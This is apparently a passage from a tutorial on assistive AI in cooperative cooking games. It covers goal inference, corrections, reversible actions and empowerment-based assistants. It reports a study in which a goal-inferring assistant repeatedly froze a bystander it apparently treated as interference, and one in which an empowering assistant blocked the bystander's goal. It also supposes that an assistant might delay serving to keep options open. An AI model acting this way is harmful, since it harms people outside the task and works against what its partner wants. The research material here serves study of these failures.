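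This reply doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's result, which concerns how often the team succeeds rather than whether the human could have brought about the result they wanted. A literal human who gets the wrong shape 40 percent of the time may take little comfort from having been able to prevent it, especially if nobody told them how.

Which robot is better on average depends on how many people signal. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, the pedagogic robot builds the right shape more often if more than half of its partners signal perfectly and the rest are literal. With a prior of 0.05, about nine in ten would need to signal, because ordinary behaviour by people who want the tall shape then causes many more mistakes.

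People who play repeatedly might learn which first move the robot understands, which would support Lazarski and Fisac's position, but neither paper tests this. Milli and Dragan suggest making the human's part easier by building robots that are simple enough to teach easily. For a game assistant, the designer could explain the convention in a tutorial, or avoid the problem by letting the partner say "low shape".

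### Recovering from a wrong goal

An assistant often can't tell which kind of mistake it has made, so it helps to know which remedies work for several kinds. In the last remedy in the table, the assistant can help without inferring a goal, by widening the range of outcomes its partner can achieve.

| | Goal missing from the list | Prior too strong | Human model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing surprise | Helps once an action fits no listed goal | Doesn't help if the action also fits the favoured goal | Helps, but can look like a missing goal |
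| Accepting corrections | Helps if the assistant doesn't force the correction to fit its list | Helps | Helps if the assistant interprets the correction properly |
| Preferring reversible steps | Allows time to find the goal | Allows time for more evidence | Allows time for corrections |
| Widening what the partner can achieve | Needs no guess about the goal | Needs no prior over the partner's actual goal | Depends on how the assistant predicts people |

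Surprise is useful because the partner doesn't have to do anything extra, but the assistant can learn from it only that something is wrong. In a cooperative game, the best response will often be a question. It has to be an open one, such as "What are you making?", so that the partner can mention David Soup. Asking "Alice, Bob or Cathy?" would repeat the designer's mistake of leaving that soup out.

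The assistant can learn more from a correction, as when AssistanceZero learned to lower a whole wall after its partner broke one block. Corrections work best when the assistant first does what the partner asks and only then tries to work out why. If the partner takes a tomato out of the pot, the assistant should leave it out even if that fits no soup on its list. Molinaro and colleagues recommend keeping a system's record of someone's goals open to revision during the work, since new information can reveal a conflict between goals or make one less relevant. In the kitchen, the assistant could show its list of soups and let the partner add a fourth.

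Reversible steps help even if neither player has noticed a mistake. Suppose, as before, that the right soup earns 20 points, the wrong one loses 10 and waiting one step loses half a point. A Bob Soup is ready, and if the partner wanted David Soup, they would use the extra step to add the onion. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that they want David Soup is above $0.5/30$, or about 1.7 percent. An assistant that can't assign a probability to a soup missing from its list can still always pause before it serves anything. Pausing wastes time whenever the soup was right, so the assistant should pause only before the few steps that nobody can undo.

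### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could also try to increase what its partner can do, without inferring what the partner wants. In the kitchen, it might clear a path to the pots, fetch clean bowls and put one of each ingredient within reach. This would help with David Soup as much as with the soups on the list.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to do this by maximising the human's *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. The version they use is the mutual information between the human's current action $a^H$ and a future state $s^+$:

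$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

If the future would be the same whatever the human partner did, the ratio is 1 and empowerment is zero. Suppose the partner is equally likely to take any of four actions, and each leads to a different soup. Their empowerment is then 2 bits. If the assistant has already filled the only pot with Bob Soup, so all four actions lead to that soup, their empowerment is 0 bits.

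The assistant can avoid calculating these probabilities directly by training neural networks to tell apart states that followed from a situation and states drawn at random. One network receives the human's latest action as input and another doesn't. The difference between their estimates shows how much the action mattered, and the assistant uses this difference as its reward.

Myers and colleagues proved that raising empowerment also raises a lower bound on the reward the human can expect, provided that the planning horizon is long, every state is reachable, and the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all rewards. The guarantee therefore applies to an average over possible goals, and a particular partner who wants David Soup could still do badly.

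They tested the method in Overcooked with a simulated human trained on recordings of people. The table shows average rewards.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate areas with different advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred a reward was a weak baseline, doing no better than a random assistant in the ring-shaped kitchen and much worse in the cramped kitchen. The results therefore don't show that empowerment would beat a good goal-inferring assistant such as CLIPS or AssistanceZero. The researchers also didn't test the method with people.

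In one game in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was already nearly full. Following the human's lead was good if they had a reason for choosing the empty pot, but if they just wanted soup quickly, finishing the nearly full one would have been better.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant and did test it with people. The assistant learns to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. For each training example, it takes the longest continuation of $i$ tokens that satisfies

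$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is a language model's probability for those tokens given the text so far, and $\eta$ is a chosen threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold corresponds to a combined probability of 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 0.73, but the fourth would reduce it to 0.22, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

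In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and later deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence for stopping at decisions, although it comes from programming, not a game. The method still relies on some inference, because the language model has to predict what people usually write next. If a programmer has an unusual aim, the assistant could complete the part they wanted to change.

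### Objections to widening people's options

People sometimes want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who choose to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only maximised empowerment might get in their way. In the kitchen, serving a soup uses up its ingredients, so they can't go into a different one, and such an assistant could have a reason to delay serving. It also has no goal to check for completion, so it can make the partner more capable but can't report that their intention has been satisfied.

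Empowering one person can also disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid mazes with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They then checked whether the bystander had less influence over later events than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

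| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring and empowering assistants both often harmed the bystander, but the goal-inferring assistant did significantly more harm when it could move any box. When it could freeze people, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander moved near the user. The researchers think it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant did harm in other ways. In one layout, it moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

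Yang and colleagues then tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original empowering assistant had harmed the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person. A two-player game has no bystander, but in a team of four, an assistant that serves one player could easily block another.

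Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to the measure itself. Mutual information counts how strongly people's actions affect the future, but not whether those effects let them reach anything they might want. It also doesn't account for people's mistakes or say how to combine the interests of several people. They propose to measure a person's power in state $s$ by

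$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $C_g(s)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they wanted it, reduced for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. The parameter $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. The suggested value is 2.

If we ignore delay, a partner who can certainly make any of four soups has a power of 2 bits. If they can certainly make only two, their power is 1 bit. If they can attempt all four but each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and their power is 0 bits. By this measure, an assistant should prefer to give the partner two soups they can certainly make rather than four that would each succeed half the time.

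Because $C_g$ depends on what people would actually do, telling a partner where the onions are increases their power even if the onions were already within reach. Heitzig and Potham report no experiments, but they argue from simplified examples that an assistant with this aim would communicate well, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, without separate rules for each. The assistant wouldn't need to know which soup its partner wants, but it would need a model of how a person who wanted each soup would behave. If the model wrongly predicted that the partner could find the onions, the assistant would have no reason to point them out.
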